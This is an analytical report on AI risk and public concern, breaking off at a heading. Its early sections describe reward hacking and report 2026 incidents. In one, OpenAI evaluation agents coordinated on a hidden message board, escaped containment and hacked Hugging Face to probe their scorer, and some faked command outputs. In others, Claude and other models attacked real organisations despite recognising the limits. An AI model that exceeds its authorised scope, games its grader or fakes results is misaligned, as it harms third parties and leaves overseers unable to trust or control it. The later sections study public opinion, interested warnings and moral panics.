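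Suppose a grader gives 60 points to a hasty but honest piece of work, 80 to a careful one and 100 to a copy of the hidden answer. The developers value the honest work at its score and the copy at nothing. A weak system can produce only the hasty work, so it is worth 60 to them. A stronger one can also produce the careful work, so it is worth 80. A system strong enough to find the hidden answer copies it, scores 100 and is worth nothing, but developers who watch only the score would think the system was still improving. Adding options can never lower the best available score, but it can lower the real value of the option that earns it.

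The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with nearly any objective would do better with more resources, and would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not reach its objective once switched off. If such a system also became better at finding ways to reach its objective than its overseers were at blocking them, they might no longer be able to stop it.

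These last steps are the most disputed. A more capable system may also be better at understanding what its makers intend, and training can reward restraint as well as success. Developers fix the faults they find, so the main question is whether they can find them fast enough, even in systems that are better at spotting faults than they are.

OpenAI published some evidence on the earlier steps in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It took full control of the machine and changed the time.

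OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the main model in the break-in and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. This fits the argument that more searching turns up more unintended means, but it is OpenAI's own analysis, and the cause could be either growing ability or the rewards that cheating had earned. A comparison between agents provides stronger evidence. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the others in unauthorised activity.

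### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

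Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal server, where other agents found it and replied.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, out of at least tens of thousands in the test. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some gave out assignments, and others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the rest. About 700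 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents used login details they had found exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but a paper about the test had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the theft of solutions. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89.

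The later investigation contradicts Fortune's July report (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been exploring rather than trying to break things. Models of this kind write out reasoning before they act, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found many such statements in a sample of 10 to 30 records. One agent refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. These reservations rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused an action, but it shows that the agents had identified the limit before crossing it.

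In about 7% of the records, the agents faked the results of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer rather than people.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. They agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI, which set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from their report. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, so their figures are good estimates, not exact counts.

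The break-in itself is better supported, because Hugging Face discovered it independently and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) claims that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and the company's report largely supports this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the internal server in the same way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, so they saw this sign but misjudged it.

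A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that time. If so, what the on-call staff had learned in June had not reached them. Wijk and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope.

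Neither report shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

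CyberScoop traces the agents' behaviour to May and says OpenAI blamed a "systemic failure of alignment and security". The date is right, but in its technical report OpenAI more mildly calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. That description is hard to reconcile with the report's timeline, in which agents had been building message boards and getting onto the internet for two months.

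### Anthropic's three incidents and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the tests, had left them connected.

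In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded on poor evidence that the internet it was using was fake. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

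Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns that these were three isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. A single model that stopped late is weak evidence of a trend. Irregular took part in the review, but it had helped cause the problem. When Anthropic published its findings, an independent review by METR was still under discussion. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

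The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government agency that tests advanced models and sells no AI. AISI ran its tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to passages that Willison quotes from its technical paper. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated and showed signs of possible deception.

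The intrusions are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the companies' new tools, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face found the first intrusion without OpenAI's help, and a government agency reported the British one. OpenAI also had to admit that its staff had let an earlier run continue after a security alert. A company could still use an embarrassing accident to advertise its model's power.

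### Disobedient agents or bad containment

Sceptics argue that the agents did what they were told and that people failed to secure the environment they worked in. Developers told the models to attack computers, turned off the safeguards and left a way out. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an "operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. Pinsent Masons points out that AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and didn't tell them what they were forbidden to do there. OpenAI's test contained impossible tasks, and the company had trained its main model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

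This reading fits much of what Anthropic and AISI reported, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly. The test's instructions allowed only one way of attacking each target, and the agents discussed that restriction at length while looking for a way around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Wijk and colleagues accept that messages from other agents may have looked like new instructions, but the first agents to break the rules had no such messages to follow.

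People who take the incidents more seriously reply that pursuing a goal past its authorised scope is itself the hazard. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. When another site republished her essay, a reader suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This is essentially Wiener's argument. If it is correct, hundreds of agents broke into a company without having any ambition of their own.

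Bad containment and bad aims can also both be at fault. Either a secure test environment or a model that reliably stopped at the edge of its authority would have prevented all of these intrusions. If containment was the main fault, better engineering should make such incidents rare even as models improve, but if the main fault is that training rewards success by any route, more capable models will keep finding gaps that their makers have overlooked. The incidents so far fit both predictions, because nobody has yet watched the repaired systems for long.

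In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the ordinary instructions and software that surround its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. No outside group has reported checking this result. The result also offers limited reassurance about the models that companies use internally, which may run without those protections.

### From overstepping to catastrophe

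The incidents show that current agents sometimes exceed their authority in tests and can do real damage when they do, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe, or even the rate of misconduct outside the tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The gap is probably mostly due to differences in how the two organisations designed their tests and what they counted. Neither rate can be assumed to apply to agents that book travel or write software for customers.

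Several steps of the modern argument also remain untested. No agent in these cases tried to gain lasting power over people or resisted being shut down by a human. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, this was closer to a deviation than to a strict loss of control. The agents operated unchecked for days mainly because nobody understood what they were doing. That weakness is still worrying, since a more capable system could do much more in the same time.

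Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should answer both questions and test whether the developer's remedies address the causes. Most of the evidence still comes from the companies, and outsiders have confirmed some findings far better than others.

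| Finding | Main source | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Strong: Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 attacked | Wijk and colleagues | Partial: independent analysis of records that OpenAI supplied |
| Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | Wijk and colleagues | Partial: a small sample of the same records |
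| Cheating increased during training | OpenAI | None reported |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic | Limited: its contractor took part in the review |
| Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs | AISI | AISI is independent of the companies, but reported on its own test |

Government testers can gain from alarm, but AISI had little to gain from revealing that its own test had targeted real people. The case evidence for overstepping therefore doesn't depend on the word of companies that might profit from fear, though the evidence about what causes overstepping still does.

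Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July 2026 was the first public sign of any of these incidents, so they cannot have caused the public concern that existed before then.

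## How to tell interest from assessment

The Hugging Face announcement can't explain concern that came before it. Most other causes are harder to rule out because they occur together. Between July and September 2026 the public learned of the break-in, read OpenAI's account of it, heard executives ask for regulation and saw heavy news coverage of all three. Someone who became more worried in those months could have been reacting to any of them.

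This problem, called confounding, affected an earlier study of attitudes to AI in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that people became less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control over it. Swiss news outlets reported heavily on AI during that period, and the study suggests that stories about errors and biases in language models probably contributed. But people could also notice errors by trying the new chatbots themselves, and two surveys cannot separate a reaction to the coverage from a reaction to the technology.

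Public concern may also cause the warnings. A company with nervous customers has a reason to talk about safety, and editors may run more stories about rogue agents when they notice that readers click on them. Behr and Iyengar (1985) tested for this reverse causation by following television news and public opinion on energy, inflation and unemployment over time. They found that the news influenced public concern, not the other way round. Actual conditions also affected concern, both directly and by leading to more coverage. The direct effect is probably weaker for autonomous AI, since people notice rising prices in their own lives but few have encountered an agent that escaped control.

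A company may also be the public's source of real evidence. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, for example, is both evidence and a message from an interested party.

### A simple model of concern

One equation can hold all of these causes:

C = a + b·R + c·S + d·M + error

C is public concern, measured for example by the percentage of people who tell a pollster they worry about AI escaping human control. R is the technical evidence that has become public, such as incidents and test results. S is the volume of messages from interested parties, with reassurances counting as negative, and M is the volume of media coverage. The constant a is the concern that would exist without any of these, perhaps because of old films or a general dread of machines. The error term covers everything else.

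The number b is how many percentage points concern rises when R goes up by one unit while S and M stay the same, and c is the equivalent for S. On the technical-risk account, b is large and c is small, and on the interest account the reverse is true. If people distrusted AI companies enough to take every warning as a trick, c could be negative.

Suppose that R and S are both 0 in a quiet month and both 1 in an alarming month, and that media volume doesn't change. Concern is 30% in the quiet month and 45% in the alarming one. The rise of 15 points could mean that b is 15 and c is 0, that b is 0 and c is 15, or that b is 10 and c is 5. A hundred more months of the same pattern would show only that b and c add up to 15. A month with an incident but no company messages would separate them. If concern in that month were 41%, b would be 11 and c would be 4. Such months are rare, because companies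 usually comment on their own incidents. With only a few of them, random error could make the estimate unreliable.

Even with a good estimate of b, a researcher who saw a small value might wrongly conclude that incidents hardly matter, because b measures only the fear that would arise without extra coverage. If an incident frightens people mainly because they read about it, most of its effect runs through M. The result also depends on how the researcher classifies documents. Counting OpenAI's technical report as evidence would tend to raise b, while counting it as a company message would tend to raise c.

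### What happened when researchers tried this on climate change

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, fitted a model of this kind to American concern about global warming. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010. According to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), the possible causes they considered included extreme weather, the number of climate articles in the journal *Science*, network news coverage, and elite cues. Elite cues are signals from politicians, executives or experts that people use to form opinions on subjects they know little about. The researchers measured these cues by congressional statements, votes and hearings.

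According to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. The two strongest influences were both elite cues. Democratic statements in Congress raised concern, and Republican votes lowered it. Media coverage also mattered, but it was largely a result of elite cues and the economy. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had no effect on national opinion.

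If fear of AI works the same way, executives and politicians may influence it more than incidents do. But the climate result is fragile. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to their model as a check, none of the causes remained statistically significant. Their technical reasons for leaving it out may be sound, but nine years of quarterly figures provide only 36 data points. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017), later used a different method on data up to 2013 and found that weather did influence concern. Data on fear of AI agents would cover an even shorter period because the agents are so new.

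Random assignment avoids confounding. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a shared subject, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would appear in. Over the week of publication, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts about the broad policy area, an increase equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. This is strong evidence that coverage causes discussion. But none of the 11 policy areas was AI, and a post about a subject doesn't necessarily express fear. Researchers also can't use this method to study the effect of an essay by Amodei, because they don't control when he publishes.

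### How far a warning should move a listener

How much an interested party's warning does influence people is a different matter from how much it should. Guerrero (2021), in *The interested expert problem and the epistemology of juries*, asks whether anyone can rationally rely on experts who have a stake in their subject. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, implies that they can, within limits. In its odds form, the rule is:

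odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give this warning if the risk were grave, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk were not grave. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is grave, which is odds of 1 to 9. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| What the listener observes | Probability if the risk is grave | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
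|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from fear warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A scientist who loses by warning warns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% |
| A company that gains from calm reassures | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 7% |
| The company that gains from fear says nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |

A warning from a company that profits from fear is weak evidence of danger. It would be worthless only if the company were just as likely to warn when the risk was not grave, as critics claim when they say it would warn anyway. It would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to warn when there was little to fear. Reassurance from a company that gains from calm is equally weak evidence. Silence from the company that profits from fear would be the most informative, because it would rarely pass up the chance to warn.

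If the company and the scientist reach their views separately, the listener can multiply the two ratios to get 7.5, which raises a 10% belief to 45%. The listener can't multiply them if the scientist is only repeating the company. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, proves this with the same rule. Suppose the scientist repeats the company's claims 80% of the time, whether or not they are true. The ratio for the repetition is 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, so it adds no evidence. A second speaker's agreement adds evidence only if that speaker would sometimes have noticed that the first was wrong.

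Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's point still holds for a hundred newspapers that print the same quotation without checking it. Yet in the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many subjects treated overlapping reports as independent, which made their beliefs swing too far. Heavy coverage of a single warning, or of a single executive's dismissal of the risk, could therefore influence the public much more than it should.

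Hearing from both sides is a limited safeguard. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines how much a decision-maker can learn from parties who provide verifiable information to influence the outcome. A sophisticated listener who knows what each party wants may learn everything relevant, even if the parties don't compete. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, although strongly opposed interests help. Most of the public is closer to this less informed listener, and a forecast about superintelligence cannot be verified when it is made. A debate between Amodei and LeCun may therefore leave its audience no better informed.

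### Why cost makes a warning more informative

The scientist's warning in the example carries more weight because it is a costly signal. Such a statement or act is informative because someone who did not believe it would lose a lot from it.

Suppose a warning brings any AI company $50 million worth of attention. Companies will warn whether or not they believe in the danger, so a warning isn't evidence that they do. Now suppose that delaying a new model costs $200 million. A company that believes the model is dangerous expects the delay to prevent a $300 million disaster, so it expects to come out $150 million ahead if it both warns and delays. A company that doesn't believe this expects to lose $150 million by doing both, so it will warn but not delay. The delay is evidence of belief because only a company that believes in the danger expects to gain from it, and a high cost alone would not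 be enough.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in 2023 and applied them to AI. A company can publicly promise to test its models, which would make it embarrassing not to. It can spend money upfront on testing facilities, or commit to later costs such as continuing verification. It can also accept costs that it may recover, for example by making its models easier to interpret. This last kind is the weakest evidence of sincerity, because the company may only be improving its models to sell more of them.

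Outsiders often can't tell what a company gave up or risked to send a signal. A company may delay a model because it is unfinished, and it risks little by making a promise if nobody checks whether the promise is kept. CSET also warns that companies may think about these sacrifices and risks differently from governments or firms in other industries.

Resignations are easier to interpret, since a person who gives up shares probably means what he says. Alexander's list of people who left includes Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human aims. Christiano later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. But people who quit in alarm make news and calm colleagues who stay do not, so to weigh the resignations, a reader would need to know how many equally informed people stayed, and why. Reassurance is also more informative when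 the speaker loses something by giving it. A safety researcher who lost her funding for announcing that the danger was small would deserve more attention than a chip seller who said the same thing.

### Seven comparisons

The two accounts make different predictions about several things that researchers can observe.

| Comparison | Interest account | Technical-risk account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
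| Experts with and without company ties | Experts worry more where their employer gains from fear, and less where it gains from calm | Equally informed experts worry about equally, whoever pays them | People choose employers partly by their views |
| Statements before and after acquiring a stake | Warnings begin or grow after the speaker acquires the stake | Warnings come first and change with the evidence | Early belief doesn't explain later publicity |
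| Costly signals | Speakers avoid costs, or accept those that hurt rivals more | Some speakers accept costs that only a believer would accept | Outsiders rarely know the real cost |
| Lobbying against public words | Companies warn in public but oppose rules that would bind them | Companies support rules that match their warnings | Much lobbying is private, and a sincere firm may oppose a bad bill |
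| Timing of public concern | Concern rises after campaigns and company messages | Concern rises after incidents and new capabilities | Campaigns often follow incidents |
| The same warning from different sources | The source matters more than the content | The content matters more than the source | Reading one message in a study is unlike following the news for years |
| Countries with and without leading AI firms | Concern is higher where the firms promote fear | Concern is similar where people have similar evidence | Warnings cross borders, and cultures differ |

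Medicine offers a good precedent for comparing experts by affiliation. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap suggests bias, although companies may also have backed more promising drugs.

Drug companies all want favourable results, whereas AI companies differ on whether they want the public to be afraid. An average across all industry staff could therefore look unbiased even if staff at one firm exaggerate the risk and staff at another are complacent about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) divides its 111 respondents into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. It also records how familiar they are with safety research, which helps to separate what they know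 from whom they work for. But researchers who are independent of companies can still have a stake. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, and safety researchers are more likely to get grants if funders are worried.

Comparing a person's statements before and after they acquired a stake avoids differences between people, but it can be unclear when the stake began. Alexander counts Amodei's remarks about superintelligence in 2013 and about an arms race in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, as early. A strict critic would count only the 2013 remarks, because an employee who works on safety already benefits if safety seems important.

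Lobbying can expose insincere reassurance as well as insincere warnings. If a company publicly called loss of control a fantasy but told its insurers it was a serious hazard, the private statement would deserve more weight.

Comparisons over time, between countries and between messages each have flaws, so it helps when they agree. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) used all three and concluded that American conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders say about it. Their doubts about evolution, however, had no connection with how much political news they followed. The same kind of study can therefore show elite influence on one belief but not another, which suggests that it doesn't simply confirm what the researcher expects.

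For AI, the comparison between countries is probably the weakest of the seven. People in countries without a leading AI firm can still read Anthropic's warnings online. National media may also cover the subject differently, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and by the outlet's politics. A difference in concern could therefore come from the news people read rather than from whether an AI company has its headquarters nearby.

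### Explaining concern and judging it

None of these comparisons can establish whether the fear is justified, because R measures evidence that has reached the public, not the danger itself. Judging whether the fear is out of proportion would require knowing how large the threat is, and experts have no agreed measure of it.

Experts do not agree on which AI risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who were asked to choose from a list of 24 types of AI risk the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers, and dangerous capabilities appeared in 21.6%.

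More facts about today's systems might not settle disagreements about AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract and compare arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, only 19% of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists were about facts, while about 40% were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasoning that speakers express and make no claim about their motives.

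Public concern about climate change can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the danger. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell from 41% in 2007 to 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, although scientists remained almost unanimous. Politicians' cues and a bad economy may explain the fall.

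## What earlier technology scares show

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated see the reverse of the climate case, in which the public fears a technology that does little harm. The editorial *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* compares the reaction to AI with earlier reactions to writing, the Industrial Revolution and satellite navigation. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some concerns about AI may fade as people get used to it, as concerns about portable cameras did. But people have also ignored correct warnings about technology, so comparing AI only with false alarms assumes that the fear of AI is exaggerated.

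### Moral panics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the theory of moral panic in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, which examined Britain's reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in the early 1960s. In a moral panic, he wrote, a person, group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values and interests. The media stereotype it; editors, bishops and politicians condemn it; and experts offer diagnoses and cures. Cohen called the people who get the blame "folk devils". Later the problem fades from view or gets worse. Some panics lead to new laws, while others survive only in folklore.

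Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, points out that Cohen explained the panic over Mods and Rockers by journalists' ordinary habits, not by a conspiracy among them. Journalists exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse to come, and repeated the words "Mod" and "Rocker" until the words themselves sounded threatening.

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria for a moral panic: people become more concerned about a group's behaviour, they are hostile to the group, they broadly agree that the threat is real, their concern is out of proportion to the harm, and it comes and goes quickly. In *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), Garland thinks this list leaves out two features that mattered to Cohen: soul-searching about a way of life, and a belief that the bad behaviour is a symptom of wider decline.

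Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three models of where panics come from. In the grassroots model, alarm grows out of anxieties many ordinary people already have. In the elite-engineered model, powerful people stir up alarm about a threat they know is exaggerated, to distract the public from problems they cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group model, alarm comes from groups in the middle levels of society, such as professional associations, religious groups and campaigners.

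A British scare about mugging in 1972–73 is the best-known candidate for the elite model. Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that it helped justify a wider law-and-order campaign. The American scare about missing children in the 1980s fits the other two models better. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed 1.5 million American children went missing every year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984. From 1985 journalists attacked the inflated claims, and attention declined. Goode and Ben-Yehuda concluded that elites usually play a marginal role in panics, and that the most effective panics combine grassroots feeling with middle-class agitation.

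In the strong version of the interest account, AI companies invented the fear to distract people. This is an elite-engineered model, so it requires evidence that executives know the danger is exaggerated. In a weaker version, companies, campaigners and news outlets each amplify a worry that people already had. This version would not require that evidence, and it would fit the pattern that Goode and Ben-Yehuda found more often.

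Some sellers have also stirred up panic to promote their products. According to Garland, producers of Acid House records tried hard to provoke alarm about the drug ecstasy at raves because it brought free publicity. The alarm worked as advertising because young people liked music that shocked their parents. Business customers aren't drawn to danger in this way, so the precedent is better evidence that firms sometimes try to cause alarm than that alarm sells AI. Garland adds that the mass media are typically the prime movers and main beneficiaries of moral panics.

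### Out of proportion to what?

Disproportion is the most important of the five criteria. Without it, "moral panic" would just mean that many people were worried and angry, which could also be true of a real danger. But an analyst can call a reaction disproportionate only after measuring the threat independently of the reaction.

This was possible for missing children, because someone could count them, but harder for mugging. Hall and colleagues claimed that street robberies had not increased, and the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their reading of the statistics and their view of how people ought to react to violence. Garland explains that such arguments are hard to settle because people usually react to a potential threat as well as to what has already happened. Autonomous AI is an extreme example, since most of what people fear hasn't happened.

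Polling alone cannot show that the public is panicking about AI, because whether too many people are afraid depends on the actual risk. If 60% of the public feared that AI would escape human control, that would perhaps be too few people given a one in five chance of a catastrophe in their lifetimes, and too many given a chance of one in ten million.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested more practical signs of disproportion, such as invented or inflated statistics and a refusal to admit that other things are equally harmful. These signs work for some claims about AI. A reader can compare a statement about how many agents attacked Hugging Face with the investigators' count, and can check whether a newspaper that covers rogue agents every day ever mentions AI fraud. Estimates of the odds of extinction can't be checked for inflation because there is no correct figure to compare them with.

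Analysts' own sympathies also affect where they find panics. Garland has read of very few cases in which sociologists called a concern they shared a panic. He describes how Philip Jenkins, after a decade of arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found so much of it that he tried to raise the alarm himself. A writer who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will easily see a panic in the same public concern about AI that seems too mild to a writer who expects superintelligence soon.

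Some critics would therefore drop the concept. Critcher reports that Cornwell and Linders, after studying the American scare about LSD in the 1960s, judged the concept virtually useless. Erich Goode replied that the LSD scare did involve stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. Both can be right, because showing that people told false stories about a drug doesn't establish how dangerous the drug was. Similarly, an AI agent might cause harm even though posters of killer robots are a poor guide to how it would do so.

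### The same worry about each new medium

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes technology scares as a repeating cycle with four stages. The first stage begins when a new technology becomes popular and people link it to something that already worries them, such as teenage crime. They tend to assume that technology changes society on its own and affects everyone in the same way, so they expect either great benefit or great harm.

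In the second stage, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. Politicians gain by looking tough on an industry and protective of children, and may avoid harder subjects such as inequality. Scientists gain funding and prestige. In the third stage, researchers start again from almost nothing, because they have no general theory for applying what they learned about the previous technology. They first ask whether the technology harms all children, and only later which children, which content and in what circumstances. In the fourth stage, their answers come too late to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and everyone moves on to it.

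In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression continued. Television, video games and social media later prompted similar worries. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* suggests that the worry moves to newer technologies because people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it.

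Orben's cycle explains some of what has happened with AI. Predictions of utopia and doom appeared together, and legislators asked scientists to assess the technology before scientists had agreed on how to do so. But her cases concern the effects of entertainment on children, and in most of them the technology's makers defended it. Parents who disliked radio could also turn it off, whereas people who fear loss of control think they might be unable to turn off an AI system.

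The cycle also doesn't show that the worries were groundless. By Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio and comics because they became worried about something else, not because evidence calmed them. She takes seriously David Collingridge's 1980 argument that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and that it is hard to control by the time they are obvious. She concludes that any policy on new technology will be something of a gamble. Someone could therefore accept what she writes about technology panics and still favour early rules on AI agents.

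### Five warnings and what became of them

The following cases all involve a physical product or process whose danger people could eventually measure, so they are more useful than the scares over radio or comics for examining whether interested parties tell the truth.

#### Edison and alternating current

Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which it could supply economically only within about a mile of the generator. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which could be sent much further because transformers raised its voltage. Edison's company published a pamphlet in 1888 warning that its competitor's system was deadly. Later that year the engineer Harold Brown, with help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in front of an audience. He called for a legal limit of 300 volts, which would have removed Westinghouse's advantage. Brown also arranged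 for New York's first electric chair to use a Westinghouse generator. In 1889 a newspaper published letters taken from his office that revealed his ties to Westinghouse's competitors.

The danger was real, although Westinghouse insisted that his system was safe. Badly maintained high-voltage lines hung over the streets of New York, and in October 1889 current from one of them killed a lineman, John Feeks, in front of a lunchtime crowd. Edison also seems to have believed his own warnings. In 1886, well before the campaign, he wrote privately that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. But he was wrong about the remedy, because better insulation and underground cables made alternating current safe enough to use everywhere. General Electric, which absorbed Edison's company in 1892, sold it too.

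#### Butter and margarine

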